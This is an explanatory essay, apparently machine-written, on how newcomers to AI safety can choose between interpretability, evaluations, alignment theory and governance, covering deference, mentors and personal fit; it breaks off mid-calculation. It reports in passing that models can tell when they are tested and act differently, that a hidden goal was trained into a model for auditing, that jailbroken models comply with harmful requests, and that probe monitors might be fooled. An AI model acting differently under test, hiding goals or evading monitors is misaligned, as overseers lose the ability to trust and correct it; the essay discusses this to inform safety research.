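# How newcomers should choose which AI safety research agenda to join

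## The agendas on offer and why a newcomer cannot easily rank them

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. People enter the field from computer science, mathematics, law and philosophy, and most have to choose a speciality early because supervisors, funded places and jobs are mostly for a particular one.

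A research agenda is a shared line of research with its own problems, methods and reason for thinking it reduces risk from AI. Researchers call that reason a theory of change, meaning the chain of steps by which the research should make AI safer. Even good research protects nobody if one of those steps fails. For example, a tool for detecting when a model lies has to work on today's models and keep working on stronger ones, a company has to adopt it, and someone with authority has to act when it detects a lie.

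Many newcomers look for a mentor, an experienced researcher who supervises their project. Many find one through a fellowship, a funded programme in which they do mentored research for some weeks or months. MATS, a prominent fellowship, is full-time and lasts several months. A good mentor guides the newcomer with their research taste, which is trained judgement about which problems and ideas are promising. Newcomers develop their own taste slowly, because it can take months to find out whether an idea was any good, so they have to choose an agenda when they are least able to judge one.

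Four agendas cover most of the choice. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, while evaluators test what it can do and how it behaves. Alignment theorists look for definitions and proofs that would hold even for systems nobody has built yet. Governance researchers work on the laws, standards and agreements under which companies and states develop AI. The daily work differs a good deal:

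| Agenda | A working week | Background | When one learns whether a piece of work succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Running small experiments on a model's internals, plotting results, trying to break one's own explanation | Python, linear algebra, some machine learning | Hours or days for an experiment, months for a paper |
| Evaluations | Writing test tasks, timing people on them, running models, reading the logs | Software engineering, statistics | Days for a test run, much longer for whether the score predicted anything |
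| Alignment theory | Proposing definitions, hunting for proofs and counterexamples, writing up arguments | Mathematics, theoretical computer science or philosophy | A bad proof can fail in an afternoon; a bad definition can survive for years |
| Governance | Reading draft rules, talking to officials, writing briefs, working out how to enforce a rule | Law, economics, politics, or technical knowledge and clear writing | Weeks for a reader's response, years for a law and its effects |

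These are rough. A governance researcher who studies how to detect secret training runs may have a week much like an engineer's.

### Interpretability

A neural network computes with long lists of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all of them, including the activations, which are the intermediate values the network produces for each input. But nobody knows in advance what the numbers mean. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out.

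Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained how the field could make AI safer in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Developers could test a finished model for things its behaviour does not reveal, such as whether it has detected that it is being tested. They could also monitor it in use with little computation, and work out what went wrong after an incident. Much of the monitoring would use probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to predict whether some idea is present, such as that the user's request is harmful. Nanda's team tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The models often complied, but a probe could still detect from their activations that the request was harmful. Nanda added that people had so far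 had little opportunity to try to fool such a monitor, so it is uncertain how well it would work against a determined attacker.

He also described an exercise at Anthropic in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and set several teams to find it. Most found it, and a team with an interpretability tool won. This is close to the job safety researchers want done, but one exercise with a goal planted by colleagues is weak evidence about goals that arise unintentionally.

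The serious doubt about interpretability is that researchers could understand most of a model and still miss a dangerous plan in the rest. Nanda no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model is not deceiving anyone, though he doesn't expect any other approach to do so either. Doubts outside the field are blunter, and *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes reactions from other researchers that range from scepticism to dismissal.

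### Evaluations

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is a good example of an evaluator's work. Its *Progress Report* (2025) lists work on the near-term risk of losing control of frontier systems, on predicting the capabilities that could lead to it, and on how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people as they complete a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

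Ajeya Cotra gave the theory of change for evaluations in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 expert interviews conducted between March 2023 and February 2024 and hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI. In her account, evaluators should predict danger from the trend across successive models, before it appears in a finished model. The developer should already have written down what it will do at that point, such as tighten security or inform the government.

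All this depends on a test score meaning what people take it to mean. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the models barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Test results can also differ from performance at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from METR's measure with internal company figures, at an 80 per cent success rate, and found the projections 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam is criticising the extrapolated curve, so the comparison is stronger evidence against extrapolating from METR's results than against the results themselves.

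The most worrying problem for safety is that a model may pass a test only because it recognised that it was being tested, which makes a pass less informative than a failure. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that models are already good at telling when someone is testing them, and that they sometimes act differently when they can tell.

### Alignment theory

Theorists are betting that experiments on present models will not settle how models that are much stronger will behave, so they think the field needs exact accounts of what an agent is, what it means for a system to have a goal, and when that goal stays the same as the system learns. For this work to make AI safer, theorists must first find the right concepts, which is a long step. They must then use those concepts to show which kinds of system are safe, and developers must build one of those kinds.

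Critics object that the first step has not paid off. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, two interviewees faulted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), historically the most influential organisation doing this work, for relying on idealised models of agency. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that earlier theory-only projects had not worked well and that he expected the same of current ones. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's record, arguing that theory was the best available option when it did much of this work because there were no highly capable general models to experiment on. By the time of the interview, though, he thought the best work was all empirical. Nobody from MIRI was available to answer, so the case for theory was largely missing.

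AI progress since then has mixed implications for theoretical work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises reporting that reinforcement learning has driven gains in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. If that pattern holds, proofs will become easier to produce while deciding what to prove remains difficult. That would help a theorist with good judgement about which problems to work on more than a beginner whose main strength is technical skill.

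### Governance

Governance research covers quite different questions. Ben Cottier, in *Big Picture AI Safety*, wanted people to work on how an international watchdog could detect when someone is training a large model. David Krueger wanted to show policymakers how little anyone understands the inside of these systems, and to find out which rules can be enforced. For example, a ban on using AI agents for mass political persuasion might work only if governments also control who can deploy such agents.

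The usual theory of change is that research of this sort leads to a law requiring safety tests before release, and a test then catches a dangerous model that would otherwise have been released. This depends on evaluations, because a law that mandates testing is only about as useful as the tests. Cottier conceded that regulation might also backfire by slowing careful countries while reckless ones carry on, so that a reckless country builds the first very powerful system. Krueger worried that without matching norms, people would treat a law as a suggestion, as drivers do with speed limits.

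### Why nobody can simply rank them

People in the field would like to rank agendas by how much each one lowers the chance of a catastrophe, but nobody can measure that. The catastrophe has not happened, and if it never does, it will be very hard to say which research prevented it. Researchers instead argue from theories of change, which lay out the steps by which an agenda is supposed to reduce the risk. Moderate disagreements about each step can compound into a large disagreement about the agenda. In a hypothetical theory with four steps, someone who gives each step a 70 per cent chance if the earlier ones succeed will put the chance of all four succeeding at about 24 per cent, while someone who gives each step 50 per cent will put it at about 6 per cent.

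Researchers can measure more immediate results, such as whether an experiment held up or a company used the tool. Agendas with fast feedback look better by these standards, which encourages streetlighting, or working on problems because they are easy to make progress on rather than because they matter most. Fast feedback helps a beginner learn, but it is poor evidence about which agenda matters.

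Some senior researchers don't argue from detailed theories of change. When asked for one in *Big Picture AI Safety*, Richard Ngo replied that he mostly tries not to make one up, since it is "almost axiomatic that understanding things helps". Nanda has said much the same about interpretability. They may well be right, but their argument supports nearly every agenda in the table, so it cannot be used to rank them.

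A newcomer cannot get a reliable ranking from expert opinion either. The interviewer asked the 17 experts which direction would reduce existential risk the most according to their inside view, meaning their own model and arguments. Six favoured mechanistic interpretability and two spoke against it. Four favoured black-box evaluations, which test a model purely through its behaviour, and four wanted more work that helps governance. These counts do not show how common each view is among experts, because the interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and experts who did not mention a direction were not necessarily against it. The counts are also nearly three years old. They are useful as a record of what the experts disagreed about.

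Hubinger thought that only interpretability could robustly rule out deception. Cotra thought evaluations might get to 85 per cent of what was needed, while interpretability was making no headway and might not have enough time for a breakthrough. They disagreed about how long the world has and whether neural networks contain structure that people can read. The experts also disagreed about what the danger is. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly disputed it. Nora Belrose put the chance of takeover at about 1 per cent and that of a permanent, extreme concentration of wealth and power at about 5 per cent. A lie detector for AI models does little about the latter. A newcomer can avoid having to settle these disputes by deferring, which means acting on a belief mainly because trusted people hold it, but then has to decide which of these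 people to trust.

### How quickly an agenda goes out of date

The remaining obstacle is that the options change while the newcomer is still reading about them. Sparse autoencoders are the clearest case. Single neurons in a network often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts using the same neurons. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to separate these concepts. It rewrites a list of the first network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary, and training penalises it both for inaccurate reconstruction and for using many entries. If training succeeds, each entry stands for one concept.

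Many later papers refined the method or tried it on one more task. In September 2025 Nanda told newcomers that this incremental work, including some of his own papers, was the tail end of a fad. He still recommended the method for exploring strange behaviour when a researcher does not know what to look for. He had also given up on reverse-engineering a whole model, a goal that had drawn him to the field, because models seemed to have endless minor habits alongside a few readable structures. But he had become more hopeful that interpretability would be useful. He told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a low chance of an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance of a medium one.

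By December his team had reorganised around this. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that they were turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and would measure progress on concrete stand-in tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested, where simply steering the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

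It is unclear whether Nanda's view has changed again in 2026. The field has moved in two directions. Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed mainly to understand models fully, has changed its focus in the same way he did. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a shift towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can learn less from their outputs.

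Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the early evidence for superposition, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he says he now thinks he and others misread it. Preliminary audits of one language model suggest that about 90 per cent of its neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately, have one main job, and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain obscure. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on the threshold for "one thing". Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, found that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about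 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

None of this refutes Nanda. Being able to read a model's parts is not the same as understanding the whole, and Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But the sequence is sobering for someone choosing an agenda. A student who began refining sparse autoencoders in 2024 heard in 2025 that the work was a fad, and in 2026 that its premise might be mistaken. A student who decided in 2025 that the ambitious version was finished may have concluded too soon. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, by Nanda's team, offers some consolation by reporting that interpretability researchers' skills and tastes carried over well to neglected problems outside the classic agenda.

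Evaluations go out of date more mechanically, because models outgrow the tests. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By March the set was saturating, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and results depended more on choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that, on METR's original plot, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so a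 test that challenges the best models when a newcomer starts reading may be too easy by the time they can write one.

METR has responded by adding tasks that require judgement, such as designing an evaluation that its own staff would find useful. Newsroom America reports, at second hand, that the staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models have risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". It does not explain how these two statements fit together. Both verdicts come from people reading the work, since no program can score it. Someone who trained on automatically scored coding tasks would now face the harder problem of scoring judgement, where METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish.

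## Whose judgement to rely on: mentors, experts and one's own views

Nobody has time to investigate every agenda before choosing one, so every newcomer defers to others to some degree. The alternative to deferring is to rely on an inside view, which is what a person believes based on their own model and arguments. (Forecasters use the phrase differently, for a guess made without checking how often similar things happen.) An all-things-considered view is what a person believes after also giving weight to what others believe. Suppose a student finds the case for evaluations the most convincing, then learns that several researchers she respects favour interpretability. She may still favour evaluations in her inside view but find the two about equally promising in her all-things-considered view.

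### How much to work out alone

People entering AI safety often hear that they must form an inside view. Nanda's *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022) describes how he responded to that advice as an anxious student. He thought he had to decide for himself, before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which agenda was best. He also thought it was low-status to work on something because smarter people endorsed it. The task seemed impossible, he had a safe alternative in quantitative finance, and he almost gave up on the field.

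Nanda got into AI safety after realising that he could explore without risking much, since he could still go into finance afterwards. He took a year out and did three internships in a row: mathematical theory at the Future of Humanity Institute, fairness and bias in machine learning at DeepMind, and interpretability at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. During this time, a researcher at OpenAI told him that he too had started without clear views and had formed them on the job. Nanda then joined Anthropic to work on interpretability with Chris Olah, unsure that this was the best option. Months later he was glad of the choice but still had big gaps in his understanding of why the work mattered. His story is evidence that someone can start without an inside view, but weaker evidence that doing so usually goes well, because few newcomers get three internships like these.

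Nanda still saw four reasons for people to form their own views. The obvious one is truth, since trusting the wrong people leads to false beliefs. This mostly didn't convince him, because he could easily find people who were smarter than he was and had thought about a problem for longer, and average their opinions. Another reason is that a community thinks better when its members check popular arguments for themselves. He accepted this but would give it at most 5 per cent of his effort. He cared much more about research quality, because researchers make many small decisions every day and need a picture of what is going on to make them well. Motivation mattered most to him, as he finds it very hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, though he presented this as a fact about his own psychology.

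He may have given truth too little weight. Averaging expert opinions works for a question such as how likely a catastrophe is, but when experts favour different agendas, a newcomer cannot join the average of them. The alignment theorist Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also points out in *Dangers of deference* (2022) that borrowed opinions come without the detail that produced them, so the borrower cannot tell how new evidence should change them. A student who took up sparse autoencoders purely on trust would have struggled to judge whether the disappointing results that followed were a setback or a reason to abandon the method.

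The 5 per cent is easier to defend. The arguments for AI safety improved a good deal once more people published their own versions, which is a possible objection. But many people produced that improvement, and those most inclined to stop trying would probably have contributed least.

Nanda tries hard to form his own views and then defers a lot to others when he makes big decisions. He suggests spending perhaps 10 per cent of one's time on high-level questions in the long run, and more when choosing a career.

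### Ten researchers who disagree

In a toy example from Nanda's argument about research quality, ten good researchers hold ten different views about AI safety. An outsider has no reason to favour any of them so, all things considered, she gives each a 10 per cent chance of being right. Nanda thinks the outsider should pick one at random, adopt that person's views completely and work on their agenda, because she will get so much more done this way that it is the better bet even if only one of the ten is right.

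Whether this follows depends on how quickly output grows with immersion. Suppose that exactly one of the ten agendas is right, and that a researcher's output on an agenda equals the share of her effort she gives it, raised to a power *a*. If she commits to one agenda at random, she has a one in ten chance of producing 1 unit of useful work, so her expected useful output is 0.1. If she splits her effort evenly, a tenth of it goes to the right agenda, and she produces 0.1 raised to the power *a*.

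| Value of *a* | Expected useful output from committing to one agenda | Useful output from splitting evenly across ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Nanda's conclusion therefore depends on increasing returns to immersion (*a* above 1). That is plausible for a beginner, who may need months to learn an agenda's methods and can do little after learning only a tenth of them. Nanda compares forming an inside view of a single research area to doing a PhD. Increasing returns are less plausible for an experienced engineer who can already contribute to several agendas, or for work that draws on more than one, such as writing a law that requires safety tests.

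The example also depends on the ten researchers being about equally credible. If the outsider came to think that one of them had a 30 per cent chance of being right, committing to that researcher's agenda would give her an expected 0.3, three times what she gets from a random pick. It can therefore be worth some effort to work out whom to believe, and picking at random makes sense only for someone who has tried to tell the researchers apart and failed.

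### Building a model of the problem first

Some alignment researchers would reverse Nanda's order. They think a newcomer should first build a model of AI risk, covering what the threat is, how present systems work and what each agenda assumes, and then use it to choose an agenda. They consider choosing by personal fit dangerous because excellent work on an irrelevant problem is worth nothing, while a modest contribution to the right one still helps. They look for the narrowest project that would still be enough to solve the problem. In their view, cataloguing the quirks of one language model is too concrete because the findings may not carry over to other systems, and a general theory of algorithms is too abstract because it may produce nothing usable in time.

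But a newcomer needs a good model of AI risk to tell which projects are too concrete and which are too abstract. Someone who thinks language models are already close to human-level AI will find most theory too remote, while someone who thinks they are a dead end will consider detailed study of them a waste of time. A theorist who defends this approach admits that an agenda, including their own, can look far too abstract to one person and far too crude to another. The approach suits people who already have a model they trust, and most newcomers don't have one.

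Benson-Tilsen takes a stronger position in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) He wants newcomers to study what others have learned but to "defer as little as possible", above all on the background assumptions that decide what they investigate. He warns that people often go years without questioning those assumptions, and by then they are stuck in a research life built on them. He also thinks nobody is remotely close to knowing how to find a solution. If that is true, nobody has enough expertise on the central question to be worth deferring to.

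He says that he offers no evidence, and he is writing for people who want to work on the hardest theoretical problems, not for people who mainly want a job. His argument is much weaker for someone joining an evaluations team, because that team does know things a beginner doesn't, such as how a test can go wrong.

Newcomers who think independently also produce less varied ideas than one might hope. An alignment researcher who trained about a dozen people at MATS one summer reported that most newcomers start with the same few bad ideas. The researcher guessed that about 75 per cent of those from machine learning first propose some version of training one AI to help align another. People with a background in theory tend to reinvent methods for machines to infer what people want. The researcher thought newcomers typically need about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly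 useful, and that they get there faster by attacking their own plans and arguing with people who see the problem very differently.

MATS participants proposed plans, tried to break them, and learned to predict their mentor's objections while keeping those predictions separate from their own opinions. This seems to have worked for at least one participant, who would hear an objection, remark that they had predicted it, and still disagree. The mentor's self-described subjective impression was that the summer saved the median participant about three years. The label "bad ideas" is open to dispute, since another researcher replied that the ideas were reasonable but that each was an entire research topic rather than a solution. A newcomer who had learned only the mentor's objections might have dropped a good agenda.

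### Marking the steps one takes on trust

A newcomer can verify some steps of an argument and take others on trust. Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, borrows a method for this from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician can type "sorry" in place of an unproved step, and Lean accepts it for the time being and checks the rest. Shlegeris suggests that people write out each step of the case for their own work and mark the ones they take on trust. They can still believe a step because an expert says so, but they then know what kind of news should change their mind.

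An early argument that convinced Shlegeris was roughly that superintelligence would be a big deal and that nobody knew what goal to give it. He later saw that it skipped several questions, such as whether AI would gain power gradually and whether anyone could do useful safety work before knowing how the technology would be built. He still thinks the conclusion was right, but he had mistaken a sketch for a proof, and someone who does that may not notice a good counterargument. Experienced people make the same mistake too. Shlegeris once asked an AI safety researcher how a project would make powerful AI easier to align if it went as well as possible, and the researcher hadn't really thought about it.

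Here is how a student might mark up the case for building a lie detector for AI models, as a hypothetical example:

| Step | Why she believes it | What should change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| The detector works on today's models | She ran it herself | It misses lies of a kind she had not tried |
| It will work on stronger models | Sorry: her mentor expects so | Accuracy falls with each new generation |
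| A company will use it | Sorry: she assumed it | Engineers at a company call it too slow or too unreliable |
| Someone will act when it detects a lie | Sorry: she had not thought about it | Staff ignore similar warnings |

She has checked one of the four steps, and her mentor's expertise covers only one of the other three. She could learn more about whether a company would use the detector from half an hour with an engineer who works at one than from asking her mentor again.

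### Too little deference and too much

In a 2023 post by Ryan Kidd, the training programme MATS answered critics who feared that such programmes were filling the field with naive or overly deferential people. A commenter argued that some of the naivety comes from deferring too little, because newcomers who don't learn from experienced people rely on other newcomers instead. The commenter wanted newcomers to learn from experienced people by default, and wanted more mentors who were willing to teach.

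Kidd answered that a field can fail either way. If nobody absorbs the experts' models, it fills up with naive, overconfident work, and beginners may keep making the same basic mistakes. If everyone absorbs those models and defers to them, the field gets locked into its existing paradigms and nobody examines the assumptions behind them.

MATS guards against naivety by selecting people partly for their ability to absorb a mentor's model, and it has generally not accepted anyone without a mentor. To guard against excessive deference, it told participants to "download but don't defer". One month into the in-person phase, each had to submit a research plan covering the threat they were addressing, the project's theory of change, and its outputs and deadlines. The seminars included speakers with opposing views. Participants usually shared an office with their own stream (MATS's term for an agenda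 led by one or more mentors), but MATS tried to mix streams in housing and discussion groups. Several people changed mentors when their interests diverged.

These are sensible steps, and the research plan is worth copying outside MATS. But MATS did not report any measure of whether participants ended up thinking more independently. Someone who has just won a place with a mentor also has little reason to argue in their research plan that the mentor's agenda is mistaken.

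### What to ask a mentor

A mentor who is excellent at teaching how to do a piece of research may still be poor at judging whether it is worth doing. Nanda suggests asking how much feedback an expert gets from the world and whether they would know if they were wrong. He is more comfortable disagreeing with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers, because mathematicians find out whether their proofs work. The same expert can also get better feedback on some topics than on others. Nanda would defer to a Cambridge mathematics professor about mathematics but not about how best to teach it, since the professor has probably never tried enough methods to know.

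Newcomers can trust an interpretability mentor a good deal on how to design an experiment, because bad experiments often fail within days. They have much less reason to trust the mentor's view on whether interpretability will prevent a catastrophe, because nobody has had feedback on that. Outside review may not make up for the missing feedback. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the field moves too fast for traditional peer-reviewed publication and that AI safety researchers have built a parallel system. It is therefore worth asking a mentor which people outside their own circle have tried to prove them wrong.

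Newcomers also need to check a mentor's research skill. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Nanda warns that many mentors are not great researchers and may have bad research taste, or taste that suits a different field. Former mentees are a good source on this, particularly those whose projects failed, because they know how long the mentor took to notice the project was failing.

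To find out whether an agenda matters, Nanda first asks researchers, "why, concretely, does your research direction reduce existential risk from AI?" He also asks where they disagree most with their colleagues and why they aren't working on some other agenda. He then repeats their answers in his own words and asks what he has got wrong or left out. Experts find it easier to correct a summary than to explain from scratch, and a listener who tries to restate the argument discovers which parts he doesn't understand. People who find this hard to do on the spot can write a summary afterwards and send it to the expert for comments.

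Newcomers can next look for a mentor's crux, a belief without which the mentor would work on something else. An interpretability researcher's crux might be that behavioural tests alone can never rule out deception. The newcomer can then discuss that claim with people who reject it. Some mentors will turn out to have chosen their agenda because they enjoy it or are good at it, which are fine reasons for them but not evidence that the agenda matters. It also helps to talk to somebody who seriously considered the agenda and turned it down, because everyone working on it found a reason to join.

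Newcomers may worry about asking impressive people stupid questions. Nanda roughly estimates that when he questions an expert about something that might be wrong, the expert is right 90 per cent of the time and Nanda learns something, and the expert has missed something the other 10 per cent.

Reading is not always a good substitute for these conversations. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022) describes how a data scientist read two well-known books on AI risk and took an introductory course, but still had no coherent opinion. She knew the field mainly through online material and her local group in Finland. She could not understand why other people were worried, which made it hard to discuss the subject with them, and she was afraid of concluding that AI risk did not matter. She decided she needed safer and more personal conversations. Her question was whether to worry about AI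 at all, but a newcomer who cannot say why anyone believes in an agenda faces much the same difficulty.

Someone who cannot judge an expert's argument can still decide in advance what would make them stop trusting the expert. Benson-Tilsen recommends this in *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025). His examples include visible errors in the central part of an expert's case, and a history of plausible arguments that later turned out to be wrong. A student could write down what her mentor expects to happen in the next year and check later how much of it happened.

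### When everyone defers to the same person

Deference that is reasonable for one newcomer can mislead a whole field through what economists call an information cascade. In Nanda's example, he works on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob is a bit sceptical of Alice alone, but he sees that both Alice and Nanda believe in it, so he works on it even harder. Charlie then sees three believers and has no way of knowing that only Alice has looked into the question.

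This can lead Charlie far astray. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he is initially 50 per cent confident that the agenda is worthwhile, and that anyone who investigates an agenda is three times as likely to endorse it if it is worthwhile as if it is not. One endorsement should raise his confidence to 75 per cent. Three independent endorsements would raise it to about 96 per cent, and he will reach that figure if he counts Nanda's and Bob's endorsements as independent evidence.

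The field also loses variety. In the earlier example of ten equally credible agendas, one of which is right, if ten newcomers each pick at random, the chance that at least one of them picks the right agenda is about 65 per cent. If one picks at random and the other nine copy that choice, the chance is 10 per cent. The expected number of people on the right agenda is one in both cases, so spreading out is better only if the first person on a neglected agenda adds more than the tenth person on a crowded one. That is often likely, but an agenda that needs a large team could be an exception.

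In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Benson-Tilsen recalls working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. If asked why in 2016, he would have explained how it could eventually help control an AI's values. He now wishes he had answered that it was mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, worked on it. He thinks deference to Yudkowsky helped lead the AI safety community to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI.

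Wei Dai, a longtime writer on these problems, objected that several of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had seemed obvious at the time, and that people planning to spend their careers on AI risk could have become experts on such questions first. Benson-Tilsen answered that each of those questions would take at least a career to master, and that he certainly could not have mastered them when he was starting out. His answer is more convincing for beginners, but inexperience stops being an excuse after a few years, so Dai's objection is more convincing for everyone else.

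They agree that people defer too much, but a beginner can prevent much of the damage without deferring any less. Benson-Tilsen's main remedy is for people to say openly when they are deferring. If Bob had said "I work on this mainly because Alice and Nanda do", Charlie would have known to go and question Alice. *Tools for deferring gracefully* adds that people who adjust an estimate to fit other people's opinions should also give their original estimate. A newcomer might tell a friend that her own judgement favours governance, but that she is joining an interpretability project because two researchers she trusts recommended it. The friend can then count her judgement as new evidence and trace the recommendation to its source.

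A commenter on *Dangers of deference* proposed that people who hope to do original research should defer to others about what is worth investigating, but not about what to conclude. When someone they trust is confident of something surprising, they should look into the same things and judge for themselves.

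## How much weight to give personal fit

Personal fit is how productive and motivated a person is likely to be in a particular kind of work. A newcomer who has questioned several experts will often still find two or three agendas about equally promising. Many advisers would recommend choosing by personal fit at that point, and some would recommend it much earlier.

Personal fit consists of ability, motivation and circumstances. Ability includes patience with bugs and confidence with officials as well as mathematical talent. Motivation matters because most research fails and the researcher has to keep going anyway. People tend to forget their circumstances, which include where they can live, how much money they have and whether a good mentor will take them on. These don't feel like facts about oneself, but they affect how much a person gets done.

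Location can rule out an option. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, technical work is mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, though remote work is becoming easier to find. Anthropic told applicants for its 2026 residency, a paid research placement, that most of its full-time research roles require moving to San Francisco.

Having money gives newcomers more time to change direction. In *Surprising lessons from my research scientist job search*, Yong (2026) recalls turning down job offers and delaying a PhD to take an AI safety fellowship. The decision worked out well, but someone with debts might reasonably have taken one of the jobs.

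Mentors are scarce, and a famous one is not always the best. Nanda told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that managing people is a very different skill from research, and that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst because they have no time. A newcomer may therefore get more done on her second-choice agenda than on her first if only the second comes with a mentor who reads her drafts.

### The case for choosing mainly by fit

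In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Richard Ngo defines fit as a combination of what a person is really good at and what they really enjoy. He thinks the gap between a great fit and a mediocre one "swamps other differences in the impactfulness of most pairs" of jobs in the field. 80,000 Hours also thinks fit is probably the main influence on how much good someone does in a technical role. Neither offers data, so both views rest on the judgement of people who have watched many careers.

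Ngo also thinks research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few successes account for most of the value, among whole research directions as well as single projects. This looks like a reason to care a great deal about direction. It supports choosing by fit only if people can't tell in advance which directions will succeed, and Ngo believes he can tell to some extent. He lists several lines of work that he thinks newcomers overrate, including Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people want by observing and working with them. His advice makes most sense if a newcomer first drops the agendas she has good reason to think are poor and then chooses among the rest by fit.

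He expects people to enjoy most things they are good at. If someone has had a string of successes and still isn't excited by the work, he would probably have them change course. He also warns that people who excel at something seldom feel that they do, because they treat their own ability as normal. A more common sign is frustration that everyone else is doing the job so badly, though a few top researchers who read his draft had never felt this.

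### What good fit looks like in each kind of work

80,000 Hours gives rough tests for technical roles, some of which come from employers:

| Role | Sign of good fit |
|---|---|
| Contributor to empirical research, who builds and runs experiments | Can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, or add a complex feature to a major machine learning library in a few weeks |
| Theoretical researcher | Could have got into a top-10 PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science by aiming for it as an undergraduate |
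| Research lead, who chooses projects and manages a team | Has a PhD or could get into a good programme, which for a top-20 machine learning department takes something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author conference paper |

These tests are demanding, but there is an alternative to the theoretical one. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work, was open to people with no research background. It looked for creativity, broad mathematical knowledge, experience with proofs or algorithms, and a history of thinking hard about alignment.

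Several of the tests date from 2023 or earlier, before coding agents were very useful. Reproducing a paper with an agent's help today is weaker evidence of someone's own ability than reproducing one was then.

Governance suits a wider range of people. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* describes the work as a lot like any other research field, and counts forecasting and technical research on computing power and security as part of it. Employers quoted in an older post, *Some talent needs in AI governance*, wanted expertise in a subject. Ngo thinks beginners can acquire such expertise surprisingly fast by choosing one narrow topic, such as how to detect hidden data centres, and writing about it. He finds it very plausible that they could add something new within six months.

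Working inside a government takes different strengths. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* rates political and relationship-building skills as highly as knowledge of the subject. Most federal roles also require US citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or travel there regularly. The hours are long and the job security is poor. An official may never find out whether a policy they helped to pass did any good, which is a serious consideration for people who need to see results.

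Fit also depends on the employer. Nanda told Wiblin that some people could do a lot of good at an AI company with little interest in safety, but that most could not. Anyone doing good there would have to navigate the organisation well, make their own opportunities, and work happily with people they disagree with on important matters while still thinking independently. Nanda finds it takes effort to hold views very different from those around him, and he advises anyone who is no better at this than he is to avoid such companies.

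### Weighing fit against importance

How far fit should count depends on how well a person can judge the agendas. Here is a hypothetical example with invented numbers. A newcomer is choosing between agendas A and B. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a unit of work on A is worth twice as much as a unit on B, and a 40 per cent chance of the reverse. If the less valuable agenda is worth 1 per unit of work and the other is worth 2, the expected values are:

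- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4

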